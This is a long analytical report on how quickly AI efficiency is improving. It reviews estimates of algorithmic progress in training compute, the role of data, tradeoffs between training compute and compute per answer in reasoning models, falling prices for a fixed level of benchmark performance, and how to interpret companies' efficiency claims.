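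Progress also varies by subject. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold shared gain instead of 7.5-fold, and a 186-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models instead of 41-fold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. It estimated the highest scores developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked these limits against later models. The limits held up well on four of six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a large, general efficiency gain every year.

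In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 although their design and training setup are practically the same. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge compares this to a student raised to pass one exam. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

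Spending on data supports the argument. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data to AI companies, at around $1 billion each. Developers pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of websites where models can practise tasks. Millidge names some important new methods, above all reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but notes that even those depend on good data. Millidge calls the case "theoretically just vibes", and the essay contains no measurements.

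Millidge proposed settling the question by training models with combinations of old and new methods and old and new data, all at the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) ran a small version of this experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

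At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains. If the gains multiplied, changing both would cut compute by a factor of 44, but the measured factor was only about 15, or 1.57 times a year.

The experiment supports Millidge on the importance of data, at least for small models, but it doesn't explain rates of 6 to 60 times a year. Patel and Han didn't test artificial data, material written by experts or post-training, and some newer methods help only in larger runs. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. The results also depend partly on how closely the training data resembles the benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes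 scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than the 2019 web text, probably because the benchmarks contain little of that material.

### Tenfold, give or take a factor of five

In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed these estimates along with the older ones. Including their uncertainty, the estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

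Ho chose this range by rough judgment rather than with a formula. It draws on estimates of both catch-up and frontier progress, so it doesn't fit either question exactly. The range includes the threefold estimate, all three central results from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Scher's overall guess of 20, but not the 60 in Scher's title. Over three years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 8-fold at the lower end of the range and 125,000-fold at the upper end.

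## Reasoning models: less training, more computing per answer

These estimates count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. The omission became more serious in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before answering. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so generating ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as much compute.

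Developers teach this behaviour in post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the company's first reasoning model, describes the process. The model writes 128 attempts at each problem in mathematics, science or programming. Software or another AI model checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. Microsoft trains only on problems that the model solves between 10% and 80% of the time, because the model learns little from easier or harder ones. Microsoft limited attempts to 8,000 tokens at first, then repeatedly doubled the limit as the model improved, up to 128,000.

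### Tenfold on some benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much training compute this saves. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute. They then used the curve to find how much compute would match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times as much pre-training compute.

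They repeated this for two sets of competition mathematics problems and for other pairs of models, including a pair from Anthropic. The gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

The Anthropic pair also gives a rough idea of where the gain comes from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and Ho and Berg assume it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally, so in a tenfold gain each would account for a factor of roughly 3. But extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. Even without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain from training also came with more computing per answer.

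The tenfold figure is uncertain partly because outsiders have to guess which models share a base. It may also be too low because the fitted curve counts some gains from better methods as gains from compute, as in Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b.

Some large gains are also hypothetical, because there isn't enough text to pre-train a frontier model with many orders of magnitude more compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists reasoning training among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. That classification is reasonable for tasks that no ordinary model could do at any size, but less so for benchmarks where ordinary models keep improving with scale.

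About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models also did little better than the trend for ordinary models on a test of creative fiction and on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. One likely reason is that software can check a mathematical answer but can't easily judge a story. That isn't the full explanation, because reasoning models do well on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so reasoning may help less often in everyday work than in these tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, since reasoning models appeared.

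### Earlier ways of buying performance with inference

Even before reasoning models, developers could use more inference compute in place of some training compute. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from individual post-training techniques. Most were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute on the benchmarks they helped, and many were worth more than 20-fold. Any extra training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run, but the effect on compute per answer varied widely.

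| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Writing 100 solutions and letting a trained checker choose | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
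| Searching through possible programs and testing them | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80 times |

Prompting a model to reason step by step is the direct forerunner of reasoning training. It too improved results about as much as ten times more training compute would, but used about ten times more compute per answer. Many of the gains are lower bounds, because the researchers often knew only that a small model with the technique had beaten a larger one without it. They also found that step-by-step prompting gave smaller gains in newer models.

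### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Reasoning training lets a developer choose between a larger model and a smaller one with more effective post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller model for GPT-5, which is why its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Scaling the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

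Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning techniques, a model reaches the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Whether this is an efficiency gain, and how large, depends on which costs are included.

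| What the comparison counts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | $200 million | $20 million | 10 times less |
| The whole final run | $202 million | $22 million | 9 times less |
| The final run, plus a larger model that generated some of its data | $202 million | $222 million | 10% more |
| All of OpenAI's compute for research and development | $5 billion (2024) | $9 billion (2025, projected) | 80% more |

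The third comparison is hypothetical. It assumes that the $202 million model produced training data for the smaller one, and it counts the larger model's whole cost as part of the smaller one's. Epoch AI raises this possibility but doesn't say whether OpenAI did it. The last comparison includes experiments for all of OpenAI's models, so it isn't the cost of developing GPT-5 alone.

The dollar figures for the final runs are only illustrative. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, so chip-hours alone are uncertain by a factor of more than four.

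Developers can't keep making this saving by expanding post-training. Tripling a $2 million post-training stage adds only 2% to the cost of a $202 million run, but once post-training costs as much as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training would match it in eight months.

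### What developers disclose about post-training

In 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a programming model whose post-training used more compute than the pre-training of its base model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version while keeping the same base model.

Extra training and reinforcement learning took 85% of Composer 2.5's compute budget, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15% was the pre-training of Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor started from, the later stages used almost six times as much compute as that pre-training. But the 85% isn't all reinforcement learning, since Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes continued pre-training.

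These disclosures give proportions but no totals. Pre-training compute is easier to calculate from the details developers publish. In its main pre-training run, Microsoft AI trained a model with 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. A similar calculation for reinforcement learning would require the number and length of all attempts, including those the developer discarded.

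The share that goes to post-training also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or dollars. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If a model used the same number of operations in both stages, reinforcement learning would therefore account for two-thirds of its training cost.

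*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) proposes that researchers report the total FLOP they used for reinforcement learning and how they divided it between generating attempts, judging them and updating the model. The best division of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning probably also changes with scale. In small experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget.

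### When less training means more compute

Suppose two models perform equally well. Model A takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ per answer, while model B takes 10²⁵ to train and 10¹⁵ per answer. If both have 35 billion active parameters, A's answers are about 1,400 tokens long and B's are about 14,000. B is ten times more efficient to train but ten times less efficient to run.

After *n* answers, A has used 10²⁶ + 10¹⁴*n* FLOP and B has used 10²⁵ + 10¹⁵*n*. The totals are equal when *n* is 10¹¹.

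| Number of answers | Total for A | Total for B | Model with the lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1.01×10²⁶ | 2×10²⁵ | B, by a factor of 5 |
| 10¹¹ | 1.1×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁶ | Equal |
| 10¹² | 2×10²⁶ | 1.01×10²⁷ | A, by a factor of 5 |

A service that gives a billion answers a day reaches 10¹¹ answers in 100 days, while a laboratory may need only a few thousand. A developer that replaced A with B would appear to have made training ten times more efficient, even if the change saved no compute overall. A rate based only on training compute is therefore incomplete once developers can move compute from training to use. The same shift affects limits on the size of training runs, like the one Barnett examines, because a limit of 5×10²⁵ FLOP would forbid A and allow B.

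Researchers disagree about how long reasoning models will need extra computing per answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer answers, which take more computing every time the model is used. His evidence comes from OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, but with 100 times more reinforcement learning it rose only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

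Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this conclusion relies too heavily on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. In smaller experiments, a better reinforcement learning method more than doubled the slope. Models can also learn to reach the same score with less text. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 but 5 million with a newer model that December. The extra compute per answer needed to reach a given score can therefore shrink quickly, though developers may use the freed compute to attempt harder problems.

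The measured gain from training can become a loss when the inference budget changes. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with attempts limited to about 8,000 tokens. Compared with the original model, the trained model scored 41 percentage points higher on AIME under the same limit, but 22 points lower when allowed 64,000 tokens, because it had learned to stop early.

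### Performance as a function of spending

One remedy is to report a curve of performance against spending instead of a single score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures such curves for models released between April 2025 and April 2026, allowing them far more tokens than tests usually do.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Average gain |
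|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it uses only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since models could submit many answers and needed only one to be correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15 points when the models were told whether each submission was correct, and 8 when they weren't.

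Newer models did better mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Measuring efficiency gains at an old model's score would miss much of this progress.

Tom Cunningham reviews ways to summarise these curves in *Metrics of Agent Ability*, which METR (2026) published in July. He starts with a function *s*(*x*), the score that a model reaches with an amount *x* of money, time or tokens.

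| Measure | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed level of spending | The score keeps rising with more spending |
| Spending needed for a fixed score | The model can't reach the score at any price |
| Extra score from extra spending | The curve has no regular shape |
| Highest budget at which AI does at least as well as people | AI does better at every budget |
| Human cost divided by AI cost for the same score | The ratio can change with the score chosen |

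Of these measures, the spending needed for a fixed score is the closest to the usual efficiency gain. It would describe progress fully if each new model reached every score for the same fraction of the old cost. That doesn't seem to be the case, because in McFadyen and colleagues' tests newer models also reached scores that older ones didn't reach with any budget tested. Cunningham generally doesn't recommend one measure over another.

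METR defines the expenditure horizon as the highest budget at which AI does at least as well as people. For AI agents working on the nanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated it at $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. Above that budget, human contestants achieved more for the same money. In most of the agents' runs, training experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost, so a curve based only on the agents' own tokens would have left out most of the spending.

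Even a curve that includes experiments leaves out the cost of training the model itself, except for whatever part the developer recovers through the price. Model A would look better than model B on a curve of score against compute per answer, but the curve wouldn't show the tenfold difference in training compute. Comparing them fully requires the training compute, the compute per answer and the expected number of answers.

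## The falling price of a given level of performance

Developers rarely disclose how much compute an answer takes, but they publish their prices. Several groups have used these prices to measure how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. Their overall estimates range from about 5 to 50 times a year, with rates as high as 900 times a year for particular scores. Prices also depend on sellers' profit margins and the cost of chips, so isolating the contribution of better algorithms requires removing the effects of both.

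### The cheapest model at each date

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) applies the method behind Scher's catch-up rate to prices instead of training compute. The researchers chose a target, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and fitted a line through the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had.

Developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Epoch AI combined the two prices into one per million tokens, assuming three tokens read for every one written. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023, and in December 2024 Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score for 12 cents. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, although the first and last prices alone give a fall of about 26-fold a year.

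Across six benchmarks and many targets, the rates ran from 9 to 900 times a year, with a median of 50. Three of the lines show how such different figures arise:

| Target | Period | Models on the line | Price per million tokens | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a programming test | June 2023 to December 2024 | 6 | $3.25 to $0.12 | 9 times |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | March 2023 to December 2024 | 6 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 40 times |
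| GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond | May to December 2024 | 4 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 900 times |

The price of matching GPT-4o fell about 62-fold in seven months, and the rate of 900 times a year assumes that it would have kept falling at that pace. No price in the table fell 900-fold. Much of the fall comes from one model, Phi 4, which is the last point on all three lines. Without it, the first and last prices on the GPT-4o line would give a rate of about 29 times a year.

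How fast the price falls also depends on how hard the score is to reach. When only a frontier model can reach it, the price starts at what that model charges and drops steeply once the first small model reaches the same score. The price has less room to fall if cheap models can already reach the score.

Epoch AI thinks prices may also have started falling faster at every level of performance. Leaving out models from before 2024 raised the median rate of decline from 50-fold to 200-fold per year. The increase could reflect a real acceleration, but leaving out the earlier models also shortens the trend lines, which makes extreme rates more likely.

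Some of the price cuts were for existing models. In September 2022, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens. It may have found cheaper ways to run the model or accepted a smaller profit, and the price alone doesn't show which.

### Tokens per task

The price per token is a good guide to the price of a task only if models keep using the same number of tokens per task. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens for a task, so the task costs 2 cents. A year later, a new model costs $1 per million tokens but reasons at greater length and uses 6,000 tokens, so the same task costs 0.6 cents. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price of the task has fallen only 3.3-fold.

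Cost can also fall more slowly than token use. In the FrontierMath comparison, the number of output tokens needed for the same score fell 8.6-fold in eight months. But Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year.

Epoch AI's 2025 study left out reasoning models for this reason. Token counts made less difference among the models it included. The researchers recalculated six of the trends using the actual cost of running the tests, and the largest gap was between a price decline of 400 times a year per token and one of 200 times a year per test. In 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the study "isn't ideal evidence" for how fast costs are falling now, because it omits reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to training aimed at the benchmarks.

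### From 5–10 times a year to 3

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) measured the price of running a whole benchmark. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices came from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025.

They then fitted a regression for each of three benchmarks:

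log(price of the benchmark) = constant + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time.

The first coefficient measures how much more a better score costs at a given date. The second, β₂, measures how the price of a given score changes over time. The main analysis excluded any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier model.

The price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.7 to 11.7 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues round to 5–10. Two further steps reduce the factor to about 3. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

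| | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style mathematics | SWE-bench Verified (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Open models only | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few models |
| Open models, after removing hardware progress | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) | too few models |
| Price records: all models / open models | 53 / 35 | 42 / 30 | 13 / none |

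The threefold rate is based on two benchmarks, with 35 price records for one and 30 for the other. The number of models is even smaller if any of them changed price, because each new price counts as a separate record. The full dataset is larger, with 138 price records for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

The first step is meant to remove the effect of changing profit margins. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open model, so providers compete and can't charge much more than their costs. A fall in the price of open models should come mostly from lower costs. OpenAI or Anthropic, however, could also cut prices by accepting a smaller profit.

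This step barely changes the result for science questions but more than halves it for mathematics. Smaller profit margins can't easily explain that difference, since a developer charges the same price per token for both subjects. The closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, or learned to solve the problems with fewer tokens. If so, the step removes some technical progress along with the margins. Much of the difference could also be chance, because the intervals are wide.

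The second step divides by the improvement in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues multiply each rate by 0.7 because, they write, hardware costs have fallen by 30% a year. But the Epoch AI study they cite found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which means costs fall by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 would leave 3.5 and 3.6. The error happens to bring their results close to the 3.1 that both benchmarks would have under Epoch AI's newer estimate, in which performance per dollar improves by 49% a year.

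The right hardware figure for these 20 months is uncertain. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to newer chips, but providers kept using older ones. Peak operations per dollar may also be the wrong measure, since running a model depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If chips became better suited to inference in similar ways during 2024 and 2025, some of the threefold gain came from hardware.

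The choice of models affects the rate even more than these corrections do. With every open model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware correction alone. For mathematics, the rate after that correction was 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues argue that users will mostly choose the best-value models, and that many others were built for speed or for skills the benchmark doesn't test. That is a good reason to track the best-value models, but the threefold rate describes only those models. Like Scher's lines, it can rise simply because more developers compete to set the record.

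An earlier paper by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the hardware correction. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* compared providers' 2025 prices for older and newer open models, all running on that year's hardware. A regression gave a rate of 3 to 4 times a year, but fitting lines to the cheapest models in three performance bands gave about 12. The paper's overall range was 3 to 10.

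### Prices in 2026

The newest large study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives a faster rate. It estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, 7.9% of the cost remains after four quarters (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. The estimate uses cost per question, so it accounts for longer answers, but it reflects cheaper hardware and smaller margins as well as better algorithms.

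*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this with earlier inventions and reports that AI's price is falling 54 times faster than electricity's did in the century to 1973. The comparison makes sense only for logarithmic rates. If AI's price falls 13-fold each year, electricity's fell by a factor of 1.05 (the 54th root of 13), or about 5% a year.

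The main example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) is a 725-fold fall in price in under 18 months. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. The price fell by a factor of at least 80 per year, six times the average multiple in the same report.

Competition may explain part of that fall. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in the summer of 2026, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). If the $0.0004 reflects the cut, the same model at its original price would have been 145 times cheaper than o3, a fall of about 28 times a year. Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 5 as offering frontier intelligence at half the price of Claude Fable 5. Gundlach and colleagues turned to open models because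 of price wars like this one.

Other estimates from 2026 fall on either side of Roodman's. In February, Epoch AI roughly estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In August, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post based on measured costs per task, estimated that it had fallen by a factor of 30 in a year.

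While the price of a given level of performance fell, the cost of running a benchmark with a frontier model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year in the data for *The Price of Progress*, because the models were larger and wrote longer answers. Both can happen at once because the frontier figure follows whichever model is best at the time, rather than a fixed score. The higher spending also accounts for some of the progress in scores. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that had set a new high score, but seven are too few to settle the matter.

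List prices per token have also fallen more slowly for the most expensive models. Du (2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) sorted models by price and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest group and every 1.55 years in the middle group, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. But Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A flagship whose price drops below that moves to another group, so the flagship average can't fall far. Even in the cheapest group, prices fell only 1.9-fold a year. The price of a fixed score falls much faster because the models sold at each price also improve.

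Average spending per token depends on both the price of each model and which models customers choose. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the payments company Ramp, whose American business customers paid $1.15 per million tokens at a peak in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. In roughly the last month of that period, the share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53% to 45%. Customers therefore paid less partly because they chose weaker models, so the 41% drop doesn't measure how much cheaper any one level of performance became.

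### The same number for training and inference

The best-known estimate for training is also threefold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares both figures with Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year for training. The three halving times are close, at 8, 7.5 and 6 months, but Byrnes argues that each figure has a different explanation, which would mean that they don't confirm each other.

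Byrnes accepts the threefold rate for inference but thinks it comes mostly from distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and reach scores that used to require a larger, more expensive model.

The price of a given level of performance can fall because models take less compute to run, even if training has not become more efficient. In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and reaches a certain score. A year later, a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP training a much larger model, then uses its outputs to train a model with 30 billion parameters for another 10²⁵ FLOP. If the small model matches the old score, it needs about 30% as much compute to generate each token. But training it took as much compute as training the old model, or 11 times as much if the larger model is included.

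Even without distillation, a developer can make inference cheaper by using more compute in training. For example, training a small model on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law takes extra training compute but saves compute on every answer. Other methods save compute in both training and inference. Mixture-of-experts models, for instance, use fewer parameters per token in both, so the two rates probably share some causes.

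Byrnes doesn't measure how much distillation contributed. The best support for his view is that prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold per year in the highest performance band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that developers may have used distillation or mixture-of-experts designs more for the stronger models. But the same pattern would appear if sellers of the strongest models had started with the largest profit margins. Even without that evidence, Byrnes is convincing on the narrower point that a fall in the cost of running models can't confirm a fall in the cost of training them, because developers can lower one by raising the other.

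If the inference rate depends on distilling ever larger models, it would be hard to sustain without more chips. This matters for forecasts that use the rate, such as Tadepalli's simulation of research on a fixed stock of chips, which gives it half the weight.

Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the decline might not last. Below some number of parameters, a model probably can't work well as a general agent, however its developers train it. Heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to ordinary use.

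### The densing law

Researchers can also track the improvement in small models by counting parameters instead of dollars. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, Xiao and colleagues proposed the "densing law", under which the capability per parameter of the best open models doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows by a factor of about 10.8 a year.

"Densing Law of LLMs" uses a family of small reference models, trained in the same way at different sizes, to fit curves that predict benchmark scores from size. For any other model, the curves give an effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. A model's capability density is its effective size divided by its actual size. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 24 billion has a density of 3. The densing law is a line through the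 highest densities over time.

Like the price studies, the method follows record-setting models and is affected by training aimed at the benchmarks, which raises the measured density. It also relies on extrapolation, because the reference models are much smaller than most of the models they are used to rate.

A tenfold fall in parameters doesn't make a task ten times cheaper. Leaving profit aside, the cost of a task is roughly

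active parameters × cost per parameter for each token × tokens per task.

In their 2025 analysis, Gundlach and colleagues used the first two factors to separate the effect of smaller models from the effect of cheaper ways to run a model of a given size. They consider the number of active parameters the main influence on price, because both the operations and the memory traffic for each token grow with it. But the other factors can change at the same time. A small model may need a longer chain of reasoning to reach the same score. With long documents, much of the work is keeping track of earlier text, and that work doesn't shrink in proportion to the parameters.

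Which parameters are counted also matters. DeepSeek-V3 saves operations by using only one in 18 of its parameters for each token, but a provider still has to keep all 671 billion in memory. Cost therefore falls by less than the number of operations does, unless the provider can share that memory among many users.

The published rates are consistent with this. If parameters fell 10.8-fold a year while the price of a given score from open models fell about 4.6-fold, the other factors together must have made each task 2.3 times more expensive a year, even though chips were getting cheaper. The two studies used different models and tests, so that figure is only rough.

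A model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. If it has a tenth of the parameters but trains on ten times as much text, it takes the same amount.

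## What AI companies say about their own efficiency

AI companies usually describe their efficiency gains by comparing one product with another. A new model might be 25% faster than the last one, cost 40% less to run, or do the same work for a third of the price. Most of these gains are in inference, and the companies don't say in their announcements how long the gains took.

### From a release note to a yearly rate

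A gain by a factor of *g* over *m* months equals a yearly multiple of *g*^(12/*m*). A 40% lower cost is a gain by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The table converts four claims from 2026 to yearly multiples, assuming first that each gain took two months and then that it took a year.

| Announced gain | Baseline | Factor | Yearly multiple over two months | Yearly multiple over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
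| GPT-5.3-Codex runs 25% faster | Probably GPT-5.2-Codex | 1.25 | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 4 Neon costs 32% less per task | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.47 | 10 | 1.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less on typical workloads | Claude Opus 5 | 1.67 | 21 | 1.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8's fast mode costs a third as much per token | Opus 4.7's fast mode | 3 | 729 | 3 |

The first claim comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which attributes the speedup to improvements in infrastructure and in the software that runs the model. The claim applies to users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI doesn't name the baseline or say whether "faster" means tokens per second or time per task.

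A week later, OpenAI released a smaller version that produced more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). Much of that speed came from specialised Cerebras chips. Nine days after the release, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee saying the model was now about 30% faster, at over 1,200 tokens per second. A 30% gain every nine days would compound to a speedup of about 42,000 times in a year. The two rounded speeds give a gain of only 20%, which would compound to about 1,600 times.

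A faster answer doesn't necessarily take less compute. Providers process many users' requests together in batches. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) explains that smaller batches shorten the wait but use the chips less efficiently. Customers can therefore pay extra for speed. Anthropic's fast mode produces tokens about 2.5 times faster than normal, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode*. The price of fast mode fell from $30 to $10 per million input tokens, or from six times the normal price to twice, while the normal price stayed at $5.

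The Opus 5.5 claim is closer to a measure of efficiency because it covers the whole cost of a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) appeared on 22 September, 60 days after Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle* (2026) reported the release of Opus 5. A factor of 1.67 every 60 days would compound to a factor of 22 over a year. But Anthropic may have worked on the improvements for much longer than 60 days, and the gap between two releases is weak evidence of how soon another gain of that size will come.

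The 40% saving also combines lower prices with lower token use. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of input and output tokens by 20% and that the model uses fewer tokens per task. The price of cache reads, which let a model reuse text it has already processed, fell by 60%. According to *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic says cache reads make up most of the cost of programming and other work by AI agents. If they made up half the cost with Opus 5, the price cuts alone would lower the bill by 40% (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6). On work without cache reads, the model would have to use 25% fewer tokens to reach the same saving.

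Opus 5.5 is also more capable than Opus 5, so the saving for a fixed level of performance should be larger than 40%. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1 on most work. It costs 60% less than Fable 5.1 per input or output token, but only 20% less per cache read.

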